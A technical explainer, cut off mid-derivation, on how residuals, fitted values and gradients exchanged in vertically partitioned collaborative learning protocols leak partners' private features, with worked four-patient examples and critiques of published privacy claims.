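# What shared residuals, fitted values and gradients reveal about private data in collaborative learning

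## How organisations learn together without pooling data, and what they send each other

Often a hospital has patients' admission records and discharge dates, while a clinical laboratory has the same patients' blood tests. A model that predicts how long patients will stay would do better with both, but law, contracts or commercial caution may stop either organisation from sharing its records. Over the past two decades, statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods that let both sides keep their records and exchange numbers computed from them, such as predictions, prediction errors, or derivatives that the other side uses to adjust its part of the model. These numbers all depend on private data, so a curious partner can try to work backwards from them to the data.

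The two parties are conventionally called Alice and Bob. Here Alice is the hospital, which holds the labels (the quantity to predict, here length of stay) and some of the features (the facts used to predict it). Bob is the laboratory, which holds other features of the same patients.

The joint data is, in effect, one table with a row for each patient. Alice has some of the columns and Bob has the rest, so the table is *vertically partitioned*. If two hospitals record the same things about different patients, each has some of the rows, and their table is *horizontally partitioned*. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the vertical case, gives the example of WeBank, a Chinese bank that works with an invoice agency to build risk models of its business customers. According to the survey, parties with horizontal data usually exchange model parameters or gradients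 and each end up with a full copy of the model, whereas parties with vertical data each train and keep their own piece. Alice therefore still needs Bob for every new patient after training.

### Fitted values, residuals and gradients

Suppose a model predicts $F_i$ for patient $i$, whose true label is $y_i$. If the model was trained on that patient's record, $F_i$ is a *fitted value*. The *residual* is the true label minus the prediction, $r_i = y_i - F_i$. For example, a patient who stayed in hospital for nine days and has a fitted value of seven days has a residual of two days.

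Training means choosing the model so that some measure of error, the loss, comes out small. Take squared error with a conventional factor of one half, and differentiate with respect to the prediction:

$$L_i = \tfrac12 (y_i - F_i)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial F_i} = y_i - F_i = r_i .$$

So for squared loss, the residual is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction. Without the factor of one half, the negative gradient would be $2r_i$, which differs only by a constant factor. For other losses, the negative gradient takes the place of the residual and is called the *pseudo-residual*. With a yes/no label, logistic loss and $F_i$ on the log-odds scale, it equals $y_i - p_i$, the label minus the predicted probability.

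*Gradient* on its own usually means the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. For a linear model, $F_i = x_i^\top w$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_w \sum_i L_i = -\sum_i r_i x_i = -X^\top r .$$

A vector of residuals has one entry per person, while a gradient has one entry per parameter, each the sum of residual times feature over everyone in the batch. Individual people are therefore harder to pick out from a gradient, though less so when the batch is small.

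### Passing residuals back and forth

In *Assisted Learning* (Xian, Ding and colleagues, 2020), Alice sends Bob a *query*, a vector with one number per patient. Bob treats the numbers as labels and fits them with his own features, using any method he likes.

An example with four patients shows how a round works. Their hospital stays differ from the average by $y = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ days. Alice has one feature, $a = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, and Bob has the results of one blood test, $b = (2, 0, 0, -2)$, also measured from their average. Both use least squares.

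1. Alice fits the stays with her own feature. The best coefficient is 2, her fitted values are $(2, 2, -2, -2)$, and the residual is $(1, -1, 1, -1)$.
2. She sends that residual to Bob.
3. Bob fits it with his blood test. His coefficient is 0.5, his fitted values are $(1, 0, 0, -1)$, and he is left with $(0, -1, 1, 0)$. He stores the model and sends this new residual back.
4. Alice takes the returned vector as her new labels and starts the next round.

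In round two Alice's coefficient is $-0.5$ and Bob's is 0.25, and the remaining error halves with every round after that. The sum of Alice's coefficients over the rounds approaches 1, and so does the sum of Bob's. Pooling the data would have given the same model, since $y = a + b$ exactly. Xian and colleagues prove that, for linear regression in general, Alice eventually predicts as well as if she had everyone's features, and the gap closes exponentially fast. Other methods can overfit. In their test predicting length of stay for intensive-care patients, linear models reached the pooled result in one round, while with decision trees the error on new patients fell and then rose. Alice should stop once her cross-validation error (the error on records held out of training) no longer drops.

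In the prediction stage, when a new patient arrives, Alice asks Bob for the prediction of every model he stored, one per round, and adds them to her own. For a patient whose blood test result is 4 above average, Bob's answers would be 2, 1, 0.5 and so on.

Xian and colleagues are not consistent about what Bob returns during training. Their formal definition has him return fitted values; their step-by-step procedure has him return residuals. To Alice it makes no difference. If she sent the query $q$ and Bob's fitted values are $f$, his residual is $q - f$, and she knows $q$:

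$$q - (q - f) = f .$$

In the example, she subtracts the residuals $(0, -1, 1, 0)$ from her query $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and gets Bob's fitted values, $(1, 0, 0, -1)$. Residuals and fitted values give the sender of the query the same information, so a protocol gains no privacy by returning one instead of the other. An eavesdropper who intercepts only the reply can't convert one into the other this way, because they don't have the query.

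Bob can use the same subtraction to recover Alice's fitted values. From round two onwards, Alice sends Bob's last residual minus her fitted values. Bob sent $(0, -1, 1, 0)$ and receives $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, so her fitted values are the difference, $(-0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which is a multiple of her feature. He cannot do this in the first round because he does not know the stays.

An earlier protocol runs on nearly the same arithmetic but gives both sides the labels. van Kesteren, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Generalized Linear Models using Distributed Block Coordinate Descent*, treat Alice's columns as one block of the model and Bob's as another, and update the blocks in turn. In one round:

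1. Alice subtracts Bob's latest fitted values (zero at the start) from the labels, fits the remainder with her features, and sends Bob her fitted values.
2. Bob subtracts Alice's fitted values from the labels, fits the remainder with his features, and sends his fitted values back.

Unlike in Assisted Learning, each side refits its whole block and discards its old coefficients. On the four patients, Alice's second-round coefficient is 1.5, which equals $2 - 0.5$, the running total of her coefficients in Assisted Learning. With least squares, the running totals match the refitted coefficients in every round. Van Kesteren and colleagues extend their protocol to logistic regression and other generalised linear models, in which the parties fit a reweighted stand-in for the labels and recompute it as they go.

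They also explicitly claim that a partner who follows the rules cannot reconstruct the other side's features. They argue this by counting unknowns, since Bob sees $X_a\beta_a$, Alice's features times her coefficients, but knows neither factor. They note an exception when Alice has a single continuous feature, which Bob learns up to a constant multiple, as in the example above. Counting unknowns shows that the fitted values do not determine each feature exactly, which is much weaker than showing that they reveal nothing. With several features, the fitted values still reveal, over successive rounds, the space spanned by the columns of $X_a$.

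Long, Wu and Xia (2026), in *High-Dimensional Assisted Learning for Vertically Distributed Data with Blockwise Missingness*, adapt the block updates to organisations whose patient lists only partly overlap. In their Alzheimer's data, only 92 of the 277 records with at least some of the measurements were complete. In each update, a party sends the other one number for each patient they share, which is the sum of the sender's features weighted by its current coefficients. They state that such summaries may disclose facts about individuals, and as a remedy they study noise that each party adds once and then reuses in every later message.

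### Sending derivatives

The residual exchange in Assisted Learning suits squared error. Diao, Ding and Tarokh (2021), in *GAL* (short for Gradient Assisted Learning), replace the residual with the pseudo-residual, so that Alice can use any differentiable loss, including those for classification. Only she holds the labels. A round goes like this:

1. Alice computes the pseudo-residuals of her current predictions and sends them to every other organisation. In the stated algorithm, her predictions start out as the average label.
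2. All organisations, Alice included, fit the pseudo-residuals in parallel, each with its own features, method and fitting loss.
3. The others send Alice their fitted values. She picks non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the weighted sum match the pseudo-residuals as closely as possible.
4. She searches for the step size that most reduces her loss, takes that step, and computes new pseudo-residuals.

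With squared error, Alice's own fit for the four patients is $(2, 2, -2, -2)$ and Bob's is $(3, 0, 0, -3)$. The best weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the best step size is about 1.16. After one round, no prediction is off by more than about 0.07 days. For a new patient, Alice collects one prediction per round from each organisation and combines them using the stored weights and step sizes.

How much the first broadcast reveals depends on that starting point. If Alice starts from the average label and uses squared error, she first broadcasts $(3, 1, -1, -3)$, which is the labels shifted by a constant. In Assisted Learning, by contrast, she fits first and sends only what her own features could not explain. Bob can subtract one broadcast from the previous one, but with squared error this gives him a mixture of everyone's fitted values, in proportions that only Alice knows. Diao and colleagues acknowledge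 that pseudo-residuals may let the assisting organisations infer Alice's information, and they test optional noise as a countermeasure.

Vertical federated learning with a split network goes further and trains a single model whose parts sit in different places. Liu and colleagues call the label holder the active party and the others passive parties. Here is one round of the basic version:

1. Alice and Bob take the same small batch of patients. Bob runs his features through his part of the network and sends Alice the outputs $H_B$.
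2. Alice runs her own part, feeds both sets of outputs into the top of the network, and computes the loss.
3. She updates the parts she holds and sends Bob $\partial L / \partial H_B$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each of his outputs.
4. Bob multiplies this by the derivative of his outputs with respect to his parameters, adds up over the batch to get his gradient, and takes a step.

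If the network is reduced to a sum, $F = \alpha a + \theta b$, its similarity to exchanging residuals is easy to see. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$, Bob sends $(1, 0, 0, -1)$ and the predictions are $(2, 1, -1, -2)$. Alice sends back $(-1, 0, 0, 1)$, the residuals with their signs reversed. Bob's gradient is $-4$, so a step size of 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 0.9. In a deeper network, the returned derivative is the pseudo-residual times the slope of Alice's top layers, so Bob does not see the pseudo-residual directly.

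A split network also needs much more communication than Gradient Assisted Learning. It requires an exchange for every batch, perhaps thousands in all, whereas Gradient Assisted Learning often gets close to its final accuracy within ten rounds. At prediction time, Bob has to run his part of the network again for each new patient. Liu and colleagues describe stricter variants that encrypt the outputs and derivatives in transit.

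### Passing on nothing but predictions

In a recent line of work, the parties exchange predictions instead of residuals or derivatives. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a training protocol in which both parties, Alice and Bob, have the labels of the training records. Bob sends Alice a prediction for every record, rounded to a grid. Alice groups the records by Bob's prediction and, within each group, trains on her own features to see whether she can do better. If she can, she replaces his prediction; otherwise she adopts it. She then sends Bob her predictions for all the records, he does the same with those, and they continue until they agree. For a new patient, they replay the whole exchange with their stored models. In an online version, they exchange predictions about one case at a time and both learn the true label afterwards.

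In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025), each party trains only once. The parties form a network with no loops. Each fits the label using its own features and the predictions it receives from the parties before it, then passes on its own prediction. In the four-patient example, Bob would take Alice's predictions, $(2, 2, -2, -2)$, as an extra column, weight it by one half, add his blood test, and predict every stay exactly.

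Kearns and colleagues give a case where this works less well. The feature $x_1$ has no relation to the label $y$, and the other feature is $x_2 = y - x_1$. Together the two features give $y$ exactly, but an agent that sees only $x_1$ can do no better than predict a constant, so the next agent learns nothing from it. This also protects the first agent's data, because a feature that does not help its owner predict does not affect what the owner sends. The protection ends if the second agent passes its prediction to a third that also sees $x_1$. The third agent then recovers $y$ exactly, and its prediction depends on both features.

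The number of predictions that agents must exchange is now well understood. *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) studies chains in which any $M$ consecutive agents together see all the features. It shows that in the worst case the error above that of a pooled model can stay constant until the chain is about $M^2$ agents long, and then shrinks like $M^2$ divided by the length. The same rate holds for yes/no labels, where agents pass on log-odds. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if agents may receive predictions from two predecessors instead of one, a suitable network of finite depth matches the pooled linear model exactly. These results concern accuracy. This literature mentions privacy as a reason why agents see only part of the data, but none of these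 papers offers a guarantee that predictions keep features secret.

| Protocol | Who sees what | Who knows the labels | What the authors offer on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted Learning (Xian and colleagues) | Bob sees Alice's residuals; Alice sees his residuals or fitted values | Alice, though the formal definition treats queries as public | Raw data and methods stay put; no formal guarantee |
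| Block coordinate descent (van Kesteren and colleagues) | Each sees the other's fitted values | Both | An argument that a rule-abiding partner cannot reconstruct two or more features |
| Block updates with partial overlap (Long and colleagues) | Each sees the other's linear predictions for shared patients | All parties, for patients they hold | An admission that summaries may disclose; optional noise |
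| Gradient Assisted Learning (Diao and colleagues) | Bob sees pseudo-residuals; Alice sees fitted values | Alice | Raw data stay put; optional noise |
| Split network, unencrypted (Liu and colleagues) | Alice sees Bob's outputs; Bob sees derivatives | Alice | A cited proof that exact features are unrecoverable without prior knowledge |
| Prediction exchange (Collina and colleagues) | Each sees the other's rounded predictions | Both | Raw data stay put |
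| Networked aggregation (Kearns and colleagues) | Each agent sees its predecessors' predictions | All agents | Raw data stay put |

### What can leak, and to whom

Even if raw data stay where they are, a partner might still find out something about them. It helps to distinguish four things that might leak.

*Feature values* are the blood tests, incomes or diagnoses in the private columns. The other side may be able to recover them exactly, recover them up to an unknown multiple, or only make an educated guess. *Labels* matter most when Alice alone holds them, since a label may be a diagnosis or a loan default. *The model* is Bob's fitted coefficients or, more broadly, his ability to produce good models. Xian and colleagues distinguish between Alice copying one of Bob's models by querying it and Alice learning to imitate him on any task, after which she could assist other organisations in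 his place. *The presence of a person* is the fact that someone is in the other side's records.

Every protocol in the table requires Alice's numbers and Bob's to refer to the same people, so the parties have to match their records before training, and this usually reveals that particular people are in the data. Xian and colleagues assume the parties can match on non-private identifiers, such as a patient number or an e-mail address, while van Kesteren and colleagues assume that the records are already in the same order. If Alice sends Bob her list, he learns the name of every patient she has, including those he never tested. With private set intersection, a family of cryptographic protocols, each side learns only which people they have in common. But the overlap itself can be sensitive. If Bob's laboratory does only HIV tests, Alice learns from a match that her patient took one.

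Organisations can also hide the overlap between their lists. Liu and colleagues describe one method that adds decoys to the matching to protect a party with far fewer records than its partner. Another trains on the union of both lists and generates synthetic data for the people one side lacks, so that neither side can tell who is on both lists. This second method needs more computation and works only for yes/no labels in which one answer is much rarer than the other.

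What a partner can extract also depends on how it behaves. A *semi-honest* party, which Liu and colleagues call honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but keeps and analyses everything it receives. A *malicious* party may break the rules, for instance by sending a query that is not a residual. The claim of van Kesteren and colleagues covers only semi-honest partners, and they leave deliberate attacks to later research. This limit matters in Assisted Learning because Alice need not tell Bob what her task is, so he cannot tell whether a vector with a 1 for one patient and 0 for everybody else is a real residual or a probe aimed at that patient. Van Kesteren and colleagues suggest checking whether the fitted coefficients change smoothly from round to round, as they should in honest training, but if a probe came in the first round, Bob would have nothing to compare it to.

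## How fitted values reveal the space spanned by a partner's features

If Bob fits every query by ordinary least squares, one fixed matrix determines all his replies, and the algebra shows exactly what Alice can and cannot learn from them. Let $X$ be Bob's table, with a row for each of $n$ people and a column for each of $p$ features, none of which is a combination of the others. When Alice sends the query $q$, Bob's best coefficients are $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top q$, and he returns

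$$Hq, \qquad \text{where } H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

Statisticians write fitted values as $\hat y$ ("y-hat") and call $H$ the *hat matrix* because it turns $y$ into $\hat y$. It has one row and one column per person. Because $H$ depends only on the features, whatever Alice learns about it from one query holds for the next.

Every reply is $X$ times some coefficients, so it is a weighted sum of Bob's columns. All such sums make up the *column space* of $X$, which has $p$ dimensions. Once Alice has $p$ linearly independent replies, she knows the whole space. She can then make the replies the columns of a matrix $V$, compute $H = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, and use $H$ to work out how Bob would fit any query about these people.

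She still does not have $X$. Suppose Bob swapped his table for $XA$, where $A$ is any invertible $p \times p$ matrix, so that each new column is a mixture of the old ones. His hat matrix would be

$$XA\,(A^\top X^\top X A)^{-1}A^\top X^\top = XA\,A^{-1}(X^\top X)^{-1}(A^\top)^{-1}A^\top X^\top = H .$$

The two tables produce the same reply to every query, so Alice cannot tell them apart however many queries she sends. This gives Bob limited protection, because his table has $np$ entries while $A$ has only $p^2$. For ten features on 10,000 people, the table has 100,000 values, and once Alice knows the column space, 100 numbers remain undetermined. With a little outside knowledge, she may be able to work out many of them.

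With a single feature, the matrix $A$ is one number, so one nonzero reply reveals the feature up to a constant factor. If Alice knows that Bob standardises the feature, which means rescaling it to have mean zero and variance one, she can also work out that factor except for its sign. Van Kesteren and colleagues standardised continuous features in their experiments.

Some recent definitions of privacy do not cover the column space. *VAFL* (2026), which trains a vertical model by solving for it directly instead of in many small steps, aims to limit the reconstruction of a party's raw records and of its feature matrix "in its original feature coordinates". A partner who learned only the column space would have reconstructed nothing by that standard.

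### Four people and two features

Suppose Bob has two yes/no features, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$. Person 1 has only the first, person 2 has both, person 3 has only the second, and person 4 has neither. Bob fits without an intercept (a constant added to every prediction). His hat matrix is

$$H = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -1 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

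Alice sends the query $(1,0,0,0)$ and gets back the first column, $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13, -\tfrac13, 0)$. She then sends $(0,0,1,0)$ and gets back the third column, $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac23, 0)$. Neither is a multiple of the other, so they span Bob's column space, which consists of all vectors of the form $(s,\; s+t,\; t,\; 0)$.

Alice now knows that, for every feature Bob used, person 2's value is the sum of person 1's and person 3's, and person 4's value is zero. She doesn't know what any of the features measure, but she has person 4's exact values. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2024) warn of this case in *Additive-Effect Assisted Learning*: if a row is all zeros, any combination of its entries is also zero, which can reveal facts about that person. If Bob had included an intercept by adding a column of ones to his table, Alice could have concluded only that the values for persons 1 and 3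 have the same sum as those for persons 2 and 4.

Alice cannot tell from the replies who has which feature, because a table with the columns $(1,2,1,0)$ and $(1,0,-1,0)$, the sum and difference of Bob's real columns, has the same hat matrix. If she knew that Bob's features are yes/no, she could reject that table, and such knowledge can be enough to recover the real columns.

### When Alice chooses the queries

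The two queries in the example were each aimed at a single person, but random queries also work. *Imitation Privacy* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers an Alice who knows that Bob uses linear regression and sends him random label vectors. It shows that $\min(p,\, n-p)$ of these give her his column space with probability one. By the argument above, $p$ queries are enough, because the replies to $p$ random vectors are almost always linearly independent. Alice can also use the residuals, which are perpendicular to all of Bob's columns. They fill a space of $n-p$ dimensions, so $n-p$ queries give her all of it, and the column space is whatever is perpendicular to it. Using the residuals takes fewer queries only if Bob has more than half as many features as there are people. When $p = n$, Bob fits every query perfectly and sends it back unchanged, so his replies reveal nothing about his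 features beyond their number.

Alice does not need to know the method or the number of features in advance. To check the method, she can send one of Bob's replies back to him as a query. Least squares returns it unchanged, because it already lies in the column space. To find the number of features, she sends random queries until a reply is a linear combination of the earlier ones. In the four-person example, if Alice sends $(0,1,0,0)$ as her third query, she gets $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac13, 0)$, which is the sum of the first two replies, so Bob has two features. This procedure gives the *rank*, the number of linearly independent columns, which equals Bob's number of features because the formula for $H$ requires him to have dropped redundant columns.

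With ten features and 10,000 people, Alice can learn the number of features and the full column space from just eleven random queries. Bob would have trouble distinguishing these queries from eleven sets of noisy residuals.

Bob may even reveal his column space before training begins. Zhang and colleagues add a screening stage so that Alice can test whether Bob's data are useful. Bob draws a random matrix $U$ with $t \le p$ columns and sends $XU$. Every column of $XU$ is a linear combination of Bob's features, so the message reveals $t$ dimensions of his column space, and all of them if $t = p$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the random matrix gives limited protection that is hard to quantify, and they propose adding noise to the message.

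### What an honest run exposes

If Alice follows the protocol, she doesn't get to choose her queries, and she may learn much less. Take the block coordinate descent of van Kesteren and colleagues. Write $H_a$ and $H_b$ for the two hat matrices, $p_a$ and $p_b$ for the numbers of features, and $a^{(r)}$ and $b^{(r)}$ for the fitted values that Alice and Bob send in round $r$. Alice starts with $a^{(1)} = H_a y$. After that,

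$$a^{(r+1)} = H_a\bigl(y - b^{(r)}\bigr), \qquad b^{(r+1)} = H_b\bigl(y - a^{(r+1)}\bigr).$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$b^{(r+1)} = H_b(y - H_a y) + H_bH_a b^{(r)} = b^{(1)} + H_bH_a\, b^{(r)} .$$

So each later reply is Bob's first reply plus a vector that has passed through $H_a$ and then $H_b$. Vectors that have passed through $H_a$ lie in Alice's own column space, which has $p_a$ dimensions, and $H_b$ cannot add to that number. The first reply may contribute one more dimension. Since all the replies also lie in Bob's column space, an honest run of any length exposes at most

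$$\min(p_b,\; p_a + 1)$$

dimensions of it. The same argument with the roles reversed limits what Bob sees to $\min(p_a,\, p_b+1)$. The bound carries over to Assisted Learning with least squares, where Bob returns the change from one $b^{(r)}$ to the next, because the changes span the same space.

In the four-person example, suppose Alice has the single feature $(1,0,0,1)$ and the labels $y = (3,2,0,1)$, which equal her feature plus twice Bob's first feature. By the formula, she can see at most two dimensions, and Bob has only two.

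| Round | Labels minus Alice's fitted values | Bob's fitted values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,\; 2,\; 0,\; -1)$ | $(\tfrac43,\; \tfrac53,\; \tfrac13,\; 0)$ |
| 2 | $(\tfrac53,\; 2,\; 0,\; -\tfrac13)$ | $(\tfrac{16}{9},\; \tfrac{17}{9},\; \tfrac19,\; 0)$ |
| 3 | $(\tfrac{17}{9},\; 2,\; 0,\; -\tfrac19)$ | $(\tfrac{52}{27},\; \tfrac{53}{27},\; \tfrac1{27},\; 0)$ |
| 6, to two decimals | $(2.00,\; 2.00,\; 0.00,\; 0.00)$ | $(2.00,\; 2.00,\; 0.00,\; 0.00)$ |

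Bob's first two replies are not multiples of each other, so Alice learns as much about his features from two honest rounds as she did from her two probes. The third reply is a linear combination of the first two. From the sixth round on, all replies agree to two decimal places.

Late rounds add little numerically in any run that converges. By the recursion, the change from $b^{(r)}$ to $b^{(r+1)}$ is $(H_bH_a)^r b^{(1)}$. If we pair combinations of Alice's features with combinations of Bob's so that each pair is as strongly correlated as possible, every round multiplies the change along each pair by the square of its correlation. After ten rounds, the change along a pair with a correlation of 0.9 falls to 12% of its starting size, and with a correlation of 0.5 it falls to about a millionth. For a similar exchange, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance to the pooled solution shrinks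 exponentially, so a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of $n$ is enough for statistical purposes. Once the changes are smaller than the rounding error, further replies no longer help Alice distinguish between directions.

This does not reliably protect Bob, though, because the informative replies come first. In one experiment, van Kesteren and colleagues predict the area burned by forest fires from the data of a weather service and a fire department. They list 13 features in total, and the run took 450 rounds. With one column per feature, neither side could see more than seven dimensions of the other's space, however the features were divided. (Coding the months as separate columns raises this limit somewhat.) In exact arithmetic, the first few rounds exposed everything the run would ever expose, and the hundreds that followed only improved the fit. Van Kesteren and colleagues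 suggest capping the number of rounds to protect privacy, but a cap would have to be very low to hide any dimensions, and in a run that converges this slowly, it would greatly reduce accuracy.

The bound is most useful to Bob when Alice has few features, or features unrelated to his. If her columns are all perpendicular to his, then $H_bH_a = 0$, he sends the same vector in every round, and she learns one dimension. But Alice controls $p_a$. She could add columns of random numbers to her table and otherwise follow the protocol, and Bob would have no obvious way to tell. With thousands of people, random columns correlate only weakly with real features, so the components of Bob's vectors in the additional dimensions would be small, and rounding might hide them.

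Alice also learns from the residuals of an honest run, because each one (a query minus its reply) is perpendicular to Bob's columns and so rules out some directions for his column space. She gets at most $p_a + 1$ residuals, which narrow down the space very little when there are thousands of people and only a few features.

### Van Kesteren and colleagues' case for security

Van Kesteren and colleagues conclude that their basic protocol is "fully secure for semi-honest parties against reconstruction" of the data. They support this by counting unknowns and by arguing that the partner doesn't know how many features there are. The conclusion is correct for two or more features, apart from special cases such as the all-zero row, if it means only that a partner with no outside knowledge can't recover the exact values. The remixing argument proves this more cleanly than counting unknowns does.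 The problems are in the premises and in what the researchers infer from the conclusion.

First, the number of features is unlikely to stay secret. In an honest run, Alice can count the dimensions that Bob's replies span. If she finds $p_a$ or fewer, that number is $p_b$, barring coincidences. If she finds $p_a + 1$, she knows only that Bob has at least that many features. Van Kesteren and colleagues also note that the parties often have to share some facts about their features, for instance to avoid both entering the same one. Publishing the final coefficients reveals the number too, since there is one coefficient per feature.

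Their own method for computing standard errors, which measure how uncertain the coefficients are, also presupposes that each side knows the other's number of features. Alice's standard errors depend on how far Bob's features overlap with hers, so she needs some stand-in for his table. To get it, she places her queries side by side in a matrix $E$ and his replies in a matrix $Y$, and estimates his hat matrix as

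$$\hat H = Y E^{+},$$

where $E^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that works for matrices that are not square. She then takes the first $p_b$ eigenvectors of $\hat H$ as her substitute for Bob's features.

This estimate reproduces Bob's replies to the queries Alice sent, but it can be wrong about others. In the four-person run, her queries are always zero for person 3, so the third column of $\hat H$ is all zeros, whereas the true column is $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac23, 0)$. Alice can still rebuild the true $H$ from the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. These are combinations of Bob's replies, and the two in this run span his column space exactly. So when a run exposes all of Bob's dimensions, a semi-honest Alice computes his column space as a routine step of the protocol. In simulations by van Kesteren and colleagues with up to 100 features, the resulting standard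 errors were off by less than 3%.

Fitted values can reveal private data even when the coefficients aren't shared. In the table above, Bob shares no coefficients, but Alice still finds out that person 4 has a zero for both features. Van Kesteren and colleagues write in their appendix that "no information is revealed" if a party shares either fitted values or coefficients without the other, which is false for fitted values.

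They also describe the substitute as a rotation of the partner's data. A rotation would keep the distances between patients, so Alice would know how different any two patients are in Bob's records. She learns less than that from the hat matrix, because $A$ may stretch and shear the data as well as rotate them. De Jong, Kamphorst and Kroes (2022), in *Differentially private block coordinate descent for linear regression on vertically partitioned data*, report from conversations with van Kesteren and colleagues that the data are better protected than they would be by a rotation. But they say they cannot tell how well the protocol protects the data, and give this as one reason for adding noise to it.

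### What the final coefficients add

Suppose Bob publishes his final coefficients $\beta$, as he might if the purpose of the study is to report them. Alice already has his final fitted values, $X\beta$. Van Kesteren and colleagues have her estimate his table as

$$\hat X = X\beta\,\frac{\beta^\top}{\beta^\top\beta},$$

and they find that this reveals a share $1/P$ of the variance in the data, where $P$ is the number of features. They obtained the figure from simulations with 20 uncorrelated features of equal variance. If Bob shared the coefficients of $R$ rounds, the share in these simulations was $R/P$, and at $R = P$ Alice had the whole table.

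The average does not show how unevenly the leak can be spread across features. In the four-person run, Bob's final coefficients are $(2, 0)$ and his fitted values approach $(2,2,0,0)$. The formula gives Alice $(1,1,0,0)$ for his first feature and zeros for his second. This recovers half of the total sum of squares, as $1/P$ predicts for two features, but Alice has the first feature exactly and nothing about the second. In *Privacy Preserving Regression Modelling via Distributed Computation*, Sanil, Karr and colleagues (2004) warned that, in an earlier protocol for vertically partitioned data, a feature is at risk if the model fits almost perfectly and every other feature's coefficient is close to zero. The risk is greater in block coordinate descent because Alice sees Bob's own contribution to the predictions, so the model as a whole need not fit well.

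The share of the sum of squares that the formula reveals can also fall below $1/P$, although van Kesteren and colleagues say $1/P$ is a lower bound when features are correlated. The share depends on the direction of the coefficients. With Bob's two features, coefficients of $(1,1)$ would reveal three quarters of the sum of squares, and coefficients of $(1,-1)$ only one quarter.

Their calculation also uses only one of the vectors of fitted values. If Alice knows the column space too, she was missing $p^2$ numbers before Bob published anything. The published coefficients give her $p$ equations, which leaves $p^2 - p$ unknowns. With ten features, she still needs 90 numbers to recover the full table of 100,000 values.

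Sanil and colleagues argue that an organisation with more features is safer, because each number it contributes is a sum over more of them. The algebra partly supports this, since the number of undetermined values grows with the square of $p$, and an honest partner with few features of its own cannot see all the dimensions. But the undetermined part is only $p/n$ of Bob's table, which is tiny in most datasets with many people.

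### Finding unusual people

Some of what the hat matrix contains concerns individuals, and Alice can read it off without knowing any feature. The diagonal entry for person $i$ is

$$h_{ii} = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is that person's row in Bob's table. Statisticians call it the person's *leverage*. It says how much Bob's fitted value for person $i$ moves when Alice raises the query for that person by one, and it lies between 0 and 1. The leverages of all the people add up to $p$, so the average is $p/n$. In the four-person example they are $\tfrac23$, $\tfrac23$, $\tfrac23$ and 0, which add up to 2.

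People with extreme values or rare combinations of values have high leverage. With ten features and 10,000 people, the average leverage is 0.001, so a patient with a leverage of 0.5 has 500 times the average. This could be due to a single very high reading or an unusual combination of individually normal readings, and the leverage alone doesn't show which.

Leverage reaches exactly 1 if, for example, one of Bob's columns marks a diagnosis that only one patient has. Bob's model can then fit that patient perfectly, whatever the query, so his fitted value for that patient always equals the number Alice sent. Alice can notice this without the hat matrix, even in an honest run, because Bob leaves a residual of zero for the same patient in every round, which is otherwise unlikely to happen by chance.

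*Secure Regression on Distributed Databases* (Karr, Lin and colleagues, 2004) lists rare or extreme values, such as very high incomes, among the ways in which an anonymous record can be traced to a person. The paper is about horizontally partitioned data. With vertically partitioned data, the parties have already matched their records, so Alice can usually identify the person in every row. She can then learn from a row's high leverage that a particular patient of hers is unusual in Bob's records.

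The rest of the matrix shows which patients resemble each other. Two patients have identical columns in $H$ exactly when their features at Bob's are identical, and Bob then gives them the same fitted value in every round. Alice can therefore sort her patients into groups that match on every feature Bob used. When Bob has only one categorical feature, such as blood type, a single honest reply is usually enough. Each patient's fitted value is the average of the query over all patients with the same blood type, so patients with the same fitted value almost certainly share a blood type, though Alice can't tell which one it is.

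More generally, $h_{ii} + h_{jj} - 2h_{ij}$ is a squared distance between persons $i$ and $j$, measured after rescaling Bob's data so that no feature or combination of features counts for more than another. In the example, it is 2 between persons 1 and 3 and $\tfrac23$ between persons 1 and 2. Alice needs the full hat matrix to compute these distances exactly. An honest run that exposes only some of the dimensions gives her a lower bound on each distance and on each person's leverage.

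### Counting bits

The number of bits Bob sends also limits leakage. If he replies in $R$ rounds and writes every value with $B$ bits, his replies can convey at most $R \times B$ bits per person. De Jong and colleagues stop after five rounds. If Bob rounded each value to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits, he would send 40 bits per person over five rounds. It takes only 33 bits to single out anyone alive, since $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion. At 64 bits per value, the usual size of a decimal number on a computer, the 450 rounds of the forest-fire run allow 28,800 bits per record, far more than the record contains.

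These figures are upper limits, and the true leak may be far smaller. Much of a fitted value reflects the query, which Alice wrote, and she could have predicted another part from her own features. The replies also overlap, because they all lie in the same few dimensions and the later ones in a converging run are nearly identical. In the four-person example, person 4's value is always zero and person 2's always follows from those of persons 1 and 3, so Alice learns nothing new from either after the first few messages. A bit count is therefore useful as a guarantee only when it is small, since a large one is compatible with almost any amount of leakage.

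The 40 bits are also an average over everyone in the data, and a malicious Alice can use the total to learn about one patient. If she sends a probe aimed at that patient, all $n$ numbers in Bob's reply describe how the patient's features relate to other people's. With 10,000 people and 8 bits per value, a single reply could hold up to 80,000 bits about one person.

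## How outside knowledge turns that space into actual values

Once Alice knows Bob's column space, she has a table $V$ whose columns span it, and she knows that his real table is

$$X = VM$$

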